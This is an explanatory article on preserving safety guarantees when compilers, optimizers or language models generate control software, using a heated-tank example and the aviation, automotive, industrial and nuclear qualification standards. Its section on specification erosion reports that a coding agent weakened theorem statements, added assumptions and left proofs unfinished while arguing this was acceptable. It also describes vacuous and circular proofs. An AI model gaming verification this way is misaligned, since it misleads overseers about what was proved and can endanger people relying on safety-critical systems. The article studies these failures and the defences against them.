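# Preserving safety guarantees when control software is generated or modified by other software

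## What a safety guarantee for control software rests on

Control software reads sensors and drives physical equipment, such as the brakes of a car, the pumps of a chemical plant, or the control surfaces of an aircraft. It usually runs in a loop on a small computer inside the equipment, which is why engineers also call it embedded software. Control software can cause harm only through the equipment it controls, so engineers argue for the safety of the whole system and treat the software as one possible cause of an accident.

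A safety guarantee is a claim, with supporting evidence, that a system will not enter a stated dangerous condition under stated assumptions. When people designed and wrote control software themselves, much of the evidence was a record of how they did it. Other software now does a growing part of that work. A generator is any software that produces or changes control software, such as a compiler, a code generator that starts from diagrams, an optimizer, a training process or a language model. The more of the designing a generator does, the less of that record there is, and whoever certifies the system has to work out how much of the guarantee the remaining evidence supports.

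### From the hazard to the machine code

In an invented example, a heated tank must never exceed 95 °C. The software turns off the heater when a temperature sensor reads 90 °C or more. To argue that the tank is safe, engineers would work down from the danger to the instructions the processor runs, then test the result.

| Step | Content for the tank |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The contents overheat and injure someone nearby |
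| System requirement | The temperature in the tank never exceeds 95 °C |
| Software requirement | Whenever the sensor reads 90 °C or more, the heater command is "off" |
| Design | A loop that reads the sensor, compares the reading with 90 and sets the heater command |
| Source code | A few lines of C, among them the comparison `reading >= 90` |
| Machine code | The compare and branch instructions that a compiler makes from those lines |
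| Tests | Readings below, at and above 90 °C, each with the heater command it should produce |

The drop from 95 °C to 90 °C has to cover the physics of the system: the heating element stays hot for a while after the current stops, the sensor may read a little low, and the loop takes time to react. If the plant's owner fits a more powerful heater, the guarantee may fail even though the code has not changed.

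Engineers connect the steps through traceability, meaning recorded links in both directions between each requirement and the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They use these links to confirm that every requirement has been implemented and tested, and to find code that serves no requirement. For the most critical aircraft software, developers must also account for machine code that the compiler added and that matches no line of the source.

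Each industry has its own standard for this work. Aviation authorities approve the software of commercial aircraft mainly under DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote together. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, and carmakers using it start from a risk assessment of the whole vehicle. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. IEC 60880 covers software that performs the most safety-critical functions in nuclear power plants.

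In most of these schemes, engineers first identify the worst consequence a software failure could have. That consequence determines the software's level, which sets how much evidence they must provide. Under DO-178C, software whose failure could bring down an aircraft is Level A and must meet 71 objectives. For 30 of them, someone other than the item's author must check it. Level D, for failures with minor effects, has 26 objectives, and only two need a separate checker. The standards also call for tool qualification, a formal process of showing that a development tool can be relied on for a stated use.

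The level also determines how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. At Level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At Level A, testers must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. The tank's rule contains a single comparison, so one test at 80 °C and one at 100 °C would satisfy even the Level A measure. Those two tests would not catch a programmer writing `>` instead of `>=`, because the two differ only at exactly 90 °C. Someone has to read the requirement to know to test that temperature.

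### Why testing alone cannot carry the claim

Running the finished system for a long time can replace the paperwork for modest safety claims, but the claims that aircraft and reactors need would require impractically long tests.

Software does not wear out. A fault sits in the program from the start and shows itself only when some input reaches it, and because inputs arrive more or less at random, so do the failures. Suppose they arrive at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $n$ hours of realistic operation is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve:

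$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ failure-free hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$ per hour. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of running a single copy.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the standard case against trying to establish such numbers by testing. Their example uses an even stricter limit, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take 1,141,550 years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure is far too little data for a sound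 estimate.

Most of the paper deals with ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to under 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

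Redundancy could support a stronger guarantee, but only if the redundant programs fail independently. For example, three teams might write the same program separately and have the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Testing also cannot establish independence at the low failure rates that matter. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours, joint failures are about a thousand times more frequent than independence predicts, yet a century of testing would most likely show none. The same argument applies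 whoever or whatever writes the versions, and the case for independence is probably weaker for three programs from the same language model than for three from separate teams.

Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.32 years of testing would be enough for a program that takes one input per day, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. A flight control system takes ten or more inputs per second, so the exception does not apply to it.

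Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that people have taken the pessimism too far. He maintains that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he grants that it won't be practical in every case. He also argues that a developer who merely follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. I think the two positions are compatible once the reliability target is specified. If the tank's owner needs only a bound of one failure in 100,000 hours, that takes 300,000 hours of operation without a failure, which a hundred identical tanks would accumulate in about four months.

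The bound holds only for the program the owner tested, under the conditions of the test. If a generator produces a new version, the count goes back to zero unless someone can prove the new program behaves like the old one.

This is why the standards demand evidence about the design as well as test results. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development statistics, on the grounds that the available methods are not trustworthy. But design evidence also has a weakness. Nobody has shown by measurement that a careful process yields one failure in a billion hours, and by the argument above nobody can. Butler and Finelli concede that at that level the choice between methods rests on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. The reasoning therefore has to be open to inspection.

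### What goes missing when software does the designing

If an assessor asks why the tank's threshold is 90 °C, the engineer who chose it can answer that the element adds up to three degrees after the cut-off and that the sensor may be off by one. The assessor can check both numbers. If a search program picked 90 because it scored best in a simulation, the assessor has only the score and no reasoning to check.

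A generator can also skip the intermediate documents, such as a design, and go straight from a requirement to finished code. The reviewer then has to compare the code with the requirement directly, which is easy for the tank but not for an engine controller with thousands of requirements. A language model will write a design document on request, but a document written after the code is not evidence of how the code was produced.

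When software writes the code, reviewers also have no one to ask about what the documents leave out, such as a rejected option or a worrying case. The aviation rule that the author and checker must be different people is also awkward to apply if the author isn't a person.

How much of this goes missing depends on the kind of generator.

A rule-based translator applies fixed rules to turn one formal description into another. Compilers do this, as do model-based code generators, which turn an engineer's block diagram into C. A person still designs the software, and the reasons for the design remain in the source text or the diagram. The remaining question is whether the translation preserved the meaning.

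An optimizer searches through many candidate designs or settings for the one with the best score. People write the scoring rule and the limits, and those stay on record, but nothing explains why the search produced a particular answer. An optimizer set up to heat the tank as fast as possible might select a cut-off of 93 °C if the simulation left out the heat stored in the element.

Training adjusts the numerical weights of a model, typically a neural network, until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high reward. The result is a large array of numbers, so no one can attach a requirement to a particular line of code. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* says that regulators therefore have to assess the training data and validation methods along with the software, and that engineers have to identify the model's limits. The railway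 standard EN 50716 does not recommend machine learning at any safety level.

A language model is trained, but the control software it writes is ordinary source code. Engineers can read, compile and test that code, which is a large advantage over a trained controller. But no fixed rule connects the request to the code, and the same request can produce different programs. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026), a study of ten senior experts at four companies, identifies determinism, reliability and traceability as the demands that make generative tools hard to adopt in this field. A post on the same study, *The close future of software engineering*, lists fourteen challenges and eleven emerging practices.

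One product can involve several of these generators. A language model may write C code that a compiler then turns into machine code, so the assessor has to deal with the problems of both.

### How common machine-written code is

The available figures come mostly from companies with a commercial interest, and the most direct ones date from 2025. Black Duck (2025), which sells application security products, commissioned Censuswide to survey 785 embedded development and security professionals. Nearly nine in ten organizations used AI coding assistants. According to Black Duck, a quarter prohibited them, and three quarters of those admitted that their developers used them anyway. For a certifier, this hidden use is worse than open use because the design record lists a human author for code that a model wrote.

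RunSafe Security (2025), which sells run-time protection for embedded systems, surveyed more than 200 professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany who work on critical infrastructure. It reported that 80.5% use AI tools in development and 83.5% have put AI-generated code into production. The second figure may be higher because some respondents counted code from suppliers, or from tools they no longer use. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reports from the same survey that nearly half the respondents run such code across multiple systems, but that testing and validation is the most common use of AI, at 28%, ahead of code generation at 19%.

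Perforce (2026), a vendor of development and code-analysis tools, surveyed 450 automotive professionals for its *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* and found that 71% use AI in product design. This figure doesn't measure machine-written code, since it combines the 24% for whom AI drives the vehicle design with the 47% for whom it affects some components. In the same survey, 36% struggled to fulfil safety requirements and prove that they had done so, so the record that code generators threaten was often already incomplete. QNX, which sells operating systems for vehicles, polled 1,100 automotive developers. SAE International's *Survey* (2026) reports that 91% of them expect AI to play a major role in future development, but this forecast is little evidence of current practice.

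The vendors' surveys all found that AI tools are now routine in embedded work, and they are probably right. But their percentages don't measure how much code the tools write, and they don't separate safety functions such as braking from other features such as dashboard menus. How much machine-written code is already in certified safety functions remains unknown.

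## Stating the guarantee so that the generator cannot weaken it

A guarantee needs a property, such as "the tank never exceeds 95 °C". It also needs assumptions about the plant and the hardware, such as how fast the heater can warm the contents, and a scope that states which program version, equipment and operating conditions the evidence covers. Engineers usually check generated code against the property alone, so a generator can break an assumption while the code still passes every check.

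The distinction comes from requirements engineering. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, outside the machine. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about the environment. Jackson's co-author Zave treats domain knowledge, the facts about the environment, as a separate thing again. The engineer then has to show that

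$$\text{domain knowledge} \;\wedge\; \text{specification} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{requirement}$$

For the tank, the requirement is the 95 °C limit and the specification is the 90 °C rule. Only the facts about the heater, the sensor and the timing connect the two.

### The tank with its assumptions written down

Besides the 3 °C of stored heat and the 1 °C of sensor error, the tank's peak temperature depends on how fast the heater warms the contents and how often the program reads the sensor. Suppose the heating rate is at most 0.8 °C per second, and the program takes a reading every 0.5 seconds and acts on it immediately.

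In the worst case the sensor reads 1 °C low. The contents are then just under 91 °C when the reading is just under 90 °C, so the heater stays on. By the next reading, the contents have gained another 0.4 °C. The program turns off the heater, and the stored heat does the rest:

$$T_{\max} = 90 + 1 + (0.8 \times 0.5) + 3 = 94.4\ °\mathrm{C}$$

Suppose an optimizer lengthens the cycle to 1.5 seconds to save processor time. The comparison `reading >= 90` is unchanged. Tests that feed in readings and check the heater command still pass, because they don't measure the time between readings. But the contents can now gain 1.2 °C between readings, and the peak is 95.2 °C.

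Solving $94 + 0.8\,\Delta \le 95$ for the cycle time gives $\Delta \le 1.25$ seconds. This limit should go into the specification next to the 90 °C rule, because the generator can change the cycle time. The heating rate can stay an assumption, since no change to the software affects it. In other systems too, if a generator can alter a quantity that the safety argument depends on, someone has to check that quantity in the generator's output.

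Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, had the same problem on a real machine. They used synthesis, in which a tool computes a controller that satisfies a logical specification by construction. Their first version waited two seconds after each command to let the motors finish. The wait was in the scheduling code, outside the specification, and when they ran the same controller without it, the forklift drove over cargo that it should have lifted. Their second version cycled about every 50 milliseconds, and for it they added a signal that the lift motor had finished, along with two new assumptions and two new guarantees to govern the signal.

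### Satisfying a guarantee by breaking its assumptions

The optimizer in the tank example broke an assumption as a side effect. A synthesis tool can do it as a way of meeting the specification. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, trace this to the formula that most such tools work from:

$$\text{assumptions} \rightarrow \text{guarantees}$$

If a specification has the form "the assumption implies the guarantee", it is violated only when the assumption holds and the guarantee fails. A controller can therefore meet the specification by making the assumption fail, even if it violates the guarantee.

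In one example, a system must grant every request in the next step, assuming that requests keep coming forever and that the environment never repeats a request before a grant. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after the first request the environment must break an assumption by either repeating the request or making no more requests.

In a similar case, Maoz and Ringert assumed that a forklift's station sensor value stays the same while the forklift is stopped, and that driving forward eventually takes it out of a station. In some runs the forklift drove forward, was still in the station at the next step, and stopped forever. This made the second assumption false, so the controller no longer had to deliver cargo. They found the cause by having the tool label each transition in the controller with the reason for it. That controller had 80 states, but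 the final two controllers had 3,412 and 2,888, too many to inspect by hand.

One remedy is to require that the environment can satisfy the assumptions whatever the controller does. Bloem and colleagues call this condition rather strong, but a tool can check it by swapping the roles of controller and environment. The condition does not help when assumptions fail without the controller forcing them to. The forklift's station sensor gave a false reading that disappeared once the forklift had stopped, which broke an assumption and sent the forklift into an endless loop of stopping. Unstable readings from the distance sensor broke another assumption, and the forklift kept driving forward without stopping at obstacles.

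A specification for control software therefore has to cover failed assumptions too. For the tank, one more rule would handle a slow or stalled cycle by turning the heater off if 1.25 seconds pass without a new reading.

### How a specification erodes

In all of these cases the specification stayed fixed. But a language model that writes both code and proofs can also edit the statement it is supposed to prove, and the result may be a valid proof of the wrong statement.

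| Form of erosion | What it could look like for the tank | Response of a proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker conclusion | The contents are below 95 °C at each reading (the later rise from stored heat is left out) | Accepts |
| Extra assumption | The heater warms the contents by at most 0.2 °C per second | Accepts |
| Gap in the proof | A marker for "unproved" replaces the step about stored heat | Accepts with a warning, in the Lean system |
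| Empty statement | The conclusion is simply "true" | Accepts |

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) reports that the first three happened. Axon compiles a small language inspired by Fortran into assembly code for ARM processors. The coding agent Claude Code wrote all of it in 34 days under Rinard's supervision, using Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs mechanically. Of the 38,188 lines of Lean, about 31,000 are theorems and their proofs. Rinard did not read the verified code, because the proofs were meant to make reading it unnecessary.

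When a proof became difficult, the agent often weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions to the statement, or left parts unproved under Lean's `sorry` keyword, and argued that this was acceptable. Rinard thinks a clearer prompting strategy might have prevented some of this. He also found that some theorems the agent got stuck on were false, or much harder than necessary. The best solution was often to add a check elsewhere in the compiler. So a stuck proof can be a good reason to change the design or even the statement, but the generator should not make that decision.

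The agent also wrote the definitions that the theorems rely on, including about 200 lines that define the meaning of the source language and about 500 that model the processor. Rinard scanned both and judged them "broadly plausibly correct", but he did not audit them rigorously. Having 700 lines to review instead of 38,000 is an advantage of this approach, but only if someone reads them closely.

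A machine model can leave out a rule that compiled code must follow. macOS reserves register x18 on ARM machines, but Axon's register allocator was storing program values in it. A test program exposed the error by giving a different result from its reference version. Axon's machine model describes the hardware, so it had no obvious place for the reservation, which is an operating system convention. Rinard notes that a correctness proof can easily miss such a case. The compiler now has an explicit check that bans x18 and two other reserved registers.

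Axon's model also differs from the real processor in how it handles a combined multiply-and-add instruction. The model rounds after each of the two operations, while the processor rounds once at the end. The theorems hold for the model, but the last bits of a result on the actual chip may differ. This would be harmless for most controllers, but it might not be for one that depends on two redundant computers producing bit-identical results.

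### Keeping the statement out of the generator's reach

The most direct countermeasure is for a person to own the specification and for a separate tool to reject any output that alters it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes such a tool for training a language model to write verified programs. The tool compares the specification in every submission with a fixed, canonical one for that task. It also compares the data types that the specification mentions, because a generator could leave a theorem's wording alone but weaken a definition it uses. The tool also rejects submissions with unchecked assumptions or incomplete proofs. Any of these failures leads to rejection even if the verifier accepts the submission. In training runs with a 35-billion-parameter model, the share of submissions that failed this audit fell to 0.4% on one set of tasks and close to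 zero on two others.

Freezing a specification also freezes its mistakes, so its owners need a rule for reopening it. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used agents to move a verified C compiler from one proof assistant to another. Under its strict rule, agents could change a statement if they found a counterexample, but not because a proof had stalled. In one case, a translated theorem had lost two of its original assumptions, and the agents repaired it only after showing with specific numbers that it was false.

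Freezing the statement works only if it was already right, and a successful build is weak evidence that it was. The first audit by Wang and colleagues found 1,091 theorem statements that had been reduced to "true" and had all passed the earlier builds. Such audits take a lot of computation. Reviewing and repairing the translated definitions took about 59% of the project's recorded language-model tokens, and all other phases, including the proofs, took the rest.

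The auditor should also be independent of the generator. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix real software issues with machine-checked proofs, uses separate agents that have not seen the intended fix. One tries to write a wrong program that still satisfies the specification. Another looks for a case where the specification conflicts with the reported issue. In roughly 3,000 audits of each kind, the agents found two specifications that were too weak and none that conflicted with the issue. The counts could be low because the specifications are good or because the auditors are poor, so anyone relying on such an audit should first test it on specifications with known faults.

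### Detecting proofs that prove nothing

A vacuous proof succeeds because the statement it proves requires nothing of the code. In the simplest case, the code has no postcondition, which is a statement of what must be true of a routine's result. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method for generating code in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a benchmark of small programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples. Of the accepted samples, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to anything in the separate specification.

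The main reason was that the method's prompt put the expected results into statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues warn that their check looks only at structure, so a sensible postcondition written directly into the code would fail it. The check takes under ten milliseconds per component, but passing it does not prove that the specification is good. With their own method, which enforces the link, 11.5% of verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. These were ordinary coding exercises, so the rates may not apply to control software.

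A link to the specification can also be circular. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes a generated routine that was supposed to decide independently whether a patient qualified for a clinical trial. Its postcondition required its answer to equal that of the specification function. The routine got its answer by calling that function, so the postcondition was trivially true and the verifier had to accept it. A simple ban on calls from the program to its own specification would prevent this.

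Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot because the statement looks substantial. Anything follows from a contradiction, including "the tank never exceeds 95 °C". *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests for this by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless symbol and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it did not depend on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. The test came out of a real case in which a formalized mathematical statement had passed as faithful when translated back into ordinary language, although its assumptions could not all be true. The checks are deliberately strict and will flag some correct statements, so someone has to review the alarms. Other tools look only for the most obvious cases. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), for example, flags conditions that consist of the word "true".

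A meaningful statement can also still allow a useless program. Axon's main theorems apply only when the compiler produces output, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy them. Rinard therefore added a totality theorem, which guarantees an output for every well-formed program.

### Testing the specification with deliberate faults

These checks all examine the statement or its proof. In a mutation check, an engineer or a tool instead puts small faults into a correct program and counts how many of the faulty versions, called mutants, the specification rejects. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) makes up to five mutants per task by swapping operators, such as plus for minus or "and" for "or". If those swaps aren't enough, a language model adds subtler faults, such as a boundary that is off by one.

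The tank has two statements to test, the software's rule about readings and the limit on the actual temperature.

| Deliberate fault | "At a reading of 90 °C or more, the heater is off" | "The contents never exceed 95 °C", with the plant's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| `>` instead of `>=` | Rejects | Accepts: the peak is still 94.4 °C |
| Threshold of 93 instead of 90 | Rejects | Rejects: the peak is 97.4 °C |
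| Cycle of 1.5 s instead of 0.5 s | Accepts | Rejects: the peak is 95.2 °C |
| Heater never turns on | Accepts | Accepts |

Neither statement is enough. The rule about readings allows the slow cycle. The temperature limit allows the wrong comparison sign, as it should, because that fault does not make the tank dangerous. Both allow a heater that never turns on, so there must also be a requirement that the tank reach its working temperature, much as Axon needed its totality theorem.

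*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) turns the result into a score called the completeness rate, which is the fraction of mutants that a specification rejects. The paper reports that the rate fits human judgment, but it compared the two on only 20 specifications, eight of which people had judged complete. *Spec-Harness* (2026) applies the rate to a routine that swaps the case of a letter. An exact specification scored 0.94, a weak one written by a language model scored 0.36, and an empty one scored 0.09. The ranking is right, but the empty specification should have scored zero. It scored higher because the verifier could not complete an unrelated range check in one mutant. The score also doesn't show which part of a specification needs repair.

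Some mutants, like the tank with the wrong comparison sign, are valid programs. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) points out that the same problem arises for routines with several acceptable answers. A mutation may turn one valid answer into another, and the check then wrongly faults the specification for accepting it. Someone has to examine each surviving mutant and decide whether it is dangerous. This may be the most useful part of the exercise for a safety case, because it makes engineers consider specific failures.

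### Whether people can check a specification they did not write

Every countermeasure so far depends at some point on a person who can tell whether the specification is right. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) states the underlying premise that a formal specification is much easier to understand than the program. If the specification is longer or harder to read than the program, the benefit of verification is unclear.

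In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people formal specifications for robots playing capture the flag and asked whether every plan that met a given specification would win the game. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could meet it, or that it was invalid because some plans would lose. They averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. The formulas were short, between 17 and 49 symbols.

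Participants tended to make the more dangerous error, which was to approve specifications that allowed a loss. They were right more than half the time about valid specifications, but less than half the time about unsafe ones. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Participants preferred a version of the formulas in English words, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy.

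The participants in this study were playing a game, were new to the task, and faced no penalty for mistakes. Siu and colleagues do not claim that the figures apply to working engineers. Earlier studies of trained people found better results but some of the same weaknesses. In one, students in a specification course interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time but incomplete operations only 63% of the time. Siu and colleagues also reanalyzed data from another study, of students and researchers who knew the notation, and again found signs that people had more trouble recognizing a mismatch than a match.

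*SpecSyn* (2026) provides more favorable evidence, since its participants rated machine-written specifications about as highly as reference ones for clarity and accuracy. But they were rating the specifications, not looking for errors, and people who tend to approve would also rate a subtly wrong specification highly. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned comprehension experiment in which one specification contains a deliberately wrong clause, to identify readers who answer from memory. A certifier could likewise plant a known error in each batch of specifications before review. If the reviewers miss it, their approval of the rest is weak evidence that those specifications are correct.

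Experts make these mistakes too. Maoz and Ringert at first assumed that their forklift's distance sensor would detect no obstacle after a turn. They inspected the resulting controller and were satisfied, but on the real floor the forklift turned in a corner, faced another wall and stopped.

Siu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers example runs next to the formula, and asking them to pick the valid specification out of several instead of approving a single one. For the tank, a reviewer could check whether the temperature curve for the slowest permitted cycle crosses 95 °C. The assumptions are easier to review if they stay in physical units. A plant engineer who can't read temporal logic can still measure whether the heater warms the contents by more than 0.8 °C per second.

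## Deciding how far the generator must be trusted

Once the tank's specification is settled, a certifier still has to decide how far to rely on the generator that turns it into code. The developers can either qualify the generator, so that its output may go into the product unchecked, or leave it unqualified and verify everything it produces. The standards allow both, and aviation developers have mostly chosen to verify the output.

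The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored Kornecki's (2007) *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, which explains why developers rarely qualified development tools under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. The standard already required verification after every development step, so qualifying a tool meant a lot of extra work for the same result. Kornecki's team looked for qualified development tools and found only a handful, although many unqualified tools had contributed to certified aircraft.

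FAA guidance of the period reduced the decision to three questions. A tool needed qualification only if the answer to all of them was yes:

- Could the tool insert an error into the airborne software, or fail to detect one?
- Will the tool's output go unverified?
- Does the tool eliminate, reduce or automate work that the standard requires?

Any tool that writes the tank's code could introduce an error into it. But if engineers verify the code, the tool needs no qualification, however unreliable it is.

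### The procedures in four industries

Under DO-178C, developers determine a tool's qualification level from the software level and whichever of three criteria describes what the tool does. The levels run from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. A companion document, DO-330, lists what developers must show at each level.

| Software level | Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software | Criterion 2: the tool automates a check, and developers also use the result to cut other work | Criterion 3: the tool could only fail to detect an error |
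|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The European aviation regulator, EASA, uses the same levels to convert older qualifications in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). The same program can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending on how developers use it. A tool that compares generated C code with a design falls under criterion 3 if it only replaces the manual comparison, but under criterion 2 if the developers also use its result to skip some tests.

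At TQL-1, the tool's developers must produce roughly the same evidence as for Level A flight software, including requirements, a design, reviewed code and thorough tests. At TQL-5, the user mainly has to show that the tool meets its stated requirements, and doesn't need to know how it was built.

ISO 26262, for road vehicles, works from two judgments. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error nor miss one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1, TD2 or TD3, depending on whether the developers have high, medium or low confidence that they would prevent or catch the tool's errors. Together these give a tool confidence level (TCL):

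| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For the other two levels, the standard lists four methods: a record of past use, an assessment of how the vendor developed the tool, validation by testing, and development under a safety standard. For the most critical vehicle functions, it recommends the last two more strongly than the others.

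IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, classifies tools by how they can affect the executable code. Class T1 tools, such as text editors, contribute nothing to it. Class T2 tools, such as test harnesses, can miss a defect but cannot create one. Class T3 tools, such as compilers and code generators, can create defects. Developers need evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or manual or, without that evidence, effective measures against failures that the tool's faults might cause.

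IEC 60880, for nuclear plants, has no comparable set of levels. Developers have to consider what a tool's errors could do and whether a later step would reveal them. They must then mitigate the errors that a translator, such as a compiler or code generator, could introduce.

### Three tools for the tank

Suppose the tank's controller has the highest criticality level in every scheme. In two projects, an engineer draws the 90 °C rule as a block diagram and a code generator turns the diagram into C. Nobody checks the C code in the first project, while someone independent of the author verifies all of it in the second. In a third project, a language model writes the C code from the written requirement.

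| Standard | Code generator, output unchecked | Code generator, output verified | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-330 | TQL-1 | No qualification | TQL-1 if unchecked, none if verified |
| ISO 26262 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1 | TCL3, unless the checks justify TD1 or TD2 |
| IEC 61508 | T3, with evidence that the tool conforms to its specification | T3, with verification to control the tool's errors | T3, with verification to control the tool's errors |
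| IEC 60880 | Mitigation rests on evidence about the tool | Mitigation rests on verification | Mitigation rests on verification |

If engineers use the unchecked generator, they must make a complete case for trusting it. They can then skip reviewing the C code against the diagram and testing each routine separately. They still have to test the finished controller against its requirements, and they need evidence about the compiler.

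If the project verifies the output, it must produce that evidence for the C code itself. A reviewer compares the code with the diagram, and testers run readings on both sides of 90 °C and at exactly 90 °C. They repeat this work whenever the generator runs again. If a program does the comparison, the project must classify that program too, at TQL-4 or TQL-5. Relying on a checker instead of the generator is usually a good trade because a checker can be much simpler. The work on checking each translation develops this idea further.

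The language model falls into the same classes as the code generator because a tool's class depends on how developers use it. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) is stricter and puts code generation by such models in the most demanding qualification category, on the grounds that the code might contain bugs. That is right if nobody verifies the code. According to the paper, a regulatory agency should also qualify any compiler before developers use it for safety-critical code, but Kornecki reports that compilers in aviation usually have no qualification. Under DO-178B, a compiler is acceptable for one product once the developers have successfully verified that product. So there is a precedent for using an unqualified translator for the most critical software.

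Code from a language model is harder to verify, though. A rule-based generator turns each block in the diagram into a few predictable lines of C, which a reviewer can check in order, while a language model's program may have any structure. The TD1 rating is also harder to justify. An engineer can list the ways a rule-based generator might fail, such as using the wrong data type or swapping inputs, and match each to a check. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so the checks must be able to catch any dangerous error in the code.

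### How SCADE KCG earned acceptance

KCG is the best-known generator to have met the top level. It is part of SCADE Suite, a design environment that Esterel Technologies developed and Ansys later acquired. Engineers draw control logic as connected blocks, and KCG translates the drawing into C. Airbus used SCADE for the flight controls of the A380.

The input language made KCG much easier to check. It descends from Lustre, a research language with a precise mathematical meaning, in which a program computes its outputs from its inputs once per cycle. The language excludes unbounded loops and memory allocation during operation. Every legal drawing therefore has one correct behavior, and testers can compare KCG's output with it. Esterel also developed KCG to the objectives for Level A software and supplied customers with the documents an authority would ask for.

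Kornecki explains that, even with those documents, an aviation authority accepts a tool only as part of a particular certification project, and use on another system may need further qualification. But the next applicant can reuse much of the evidence, so a vendor with many customers can afford a qualification that would not be worthwhile for a single tank with one comparison in its code.

The kind of design tool also matters. Kornecki found some interest in qualifying the block-diagram tools that control engineers use, and almost none for the object-oriented tools that software engineers prefer. Block diagrams usually translate into code without further help from a developer. The object-oriented tools often produce a framework that programmers fill in by hand, so qualifying the generator would provide assurance for only part of the program.

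The compiler remained a weak point. Kornecki's minimum conditions for relying on an unqualified compiler are that the generated code uses only a few simple constructs, engineers test the compiler thoroughly on a hand-written subset, and they keep the same settings throughout. These conditions are practical for a generator that always writes the same kind of C code, but not for a language model that can use any feature of C.

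### What qualification presupposes

KCG had several advantages that the procedure takes for granted, and language models lack most of them.

Qualification starts from the tool operational requirements, which describe what the tool does, where it runs and how it responds to normal and abnormal inputs. For KCG, the central requirement is that the C code behaves as the drawing does. A language model takes a request in ordinary language, which may have several reasonable readings, so no complete statement of its correct output exists. Developers could narrow the task enough to make such a statement possible, for example by having the model turn a table of thresholds into comparisons, but a short conventional program could do that job and would be far easier to qualify.

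The procedure also assumes a fixed version of the tool. EASA's guidance calls for an impact analysis when a qualified tool or its operating environment changes. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* points out that requalification is slow and expensive while new models appear quickly. A developer could keep a private copy of one model for years. It would then be clear which version wrote the code, but the developer would miss every later improvement.

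Repeatable output is easier to achieve than people often assume. DO-178B calls a tool deterministic if it gives the same output for the same input in the same environment. Kornecki notes that this definition ignores how the tool arrives at its output. Developers who run their own copy of a language model can probably meet the definition by switching off random sampling and controlling the hardware and software around the model.

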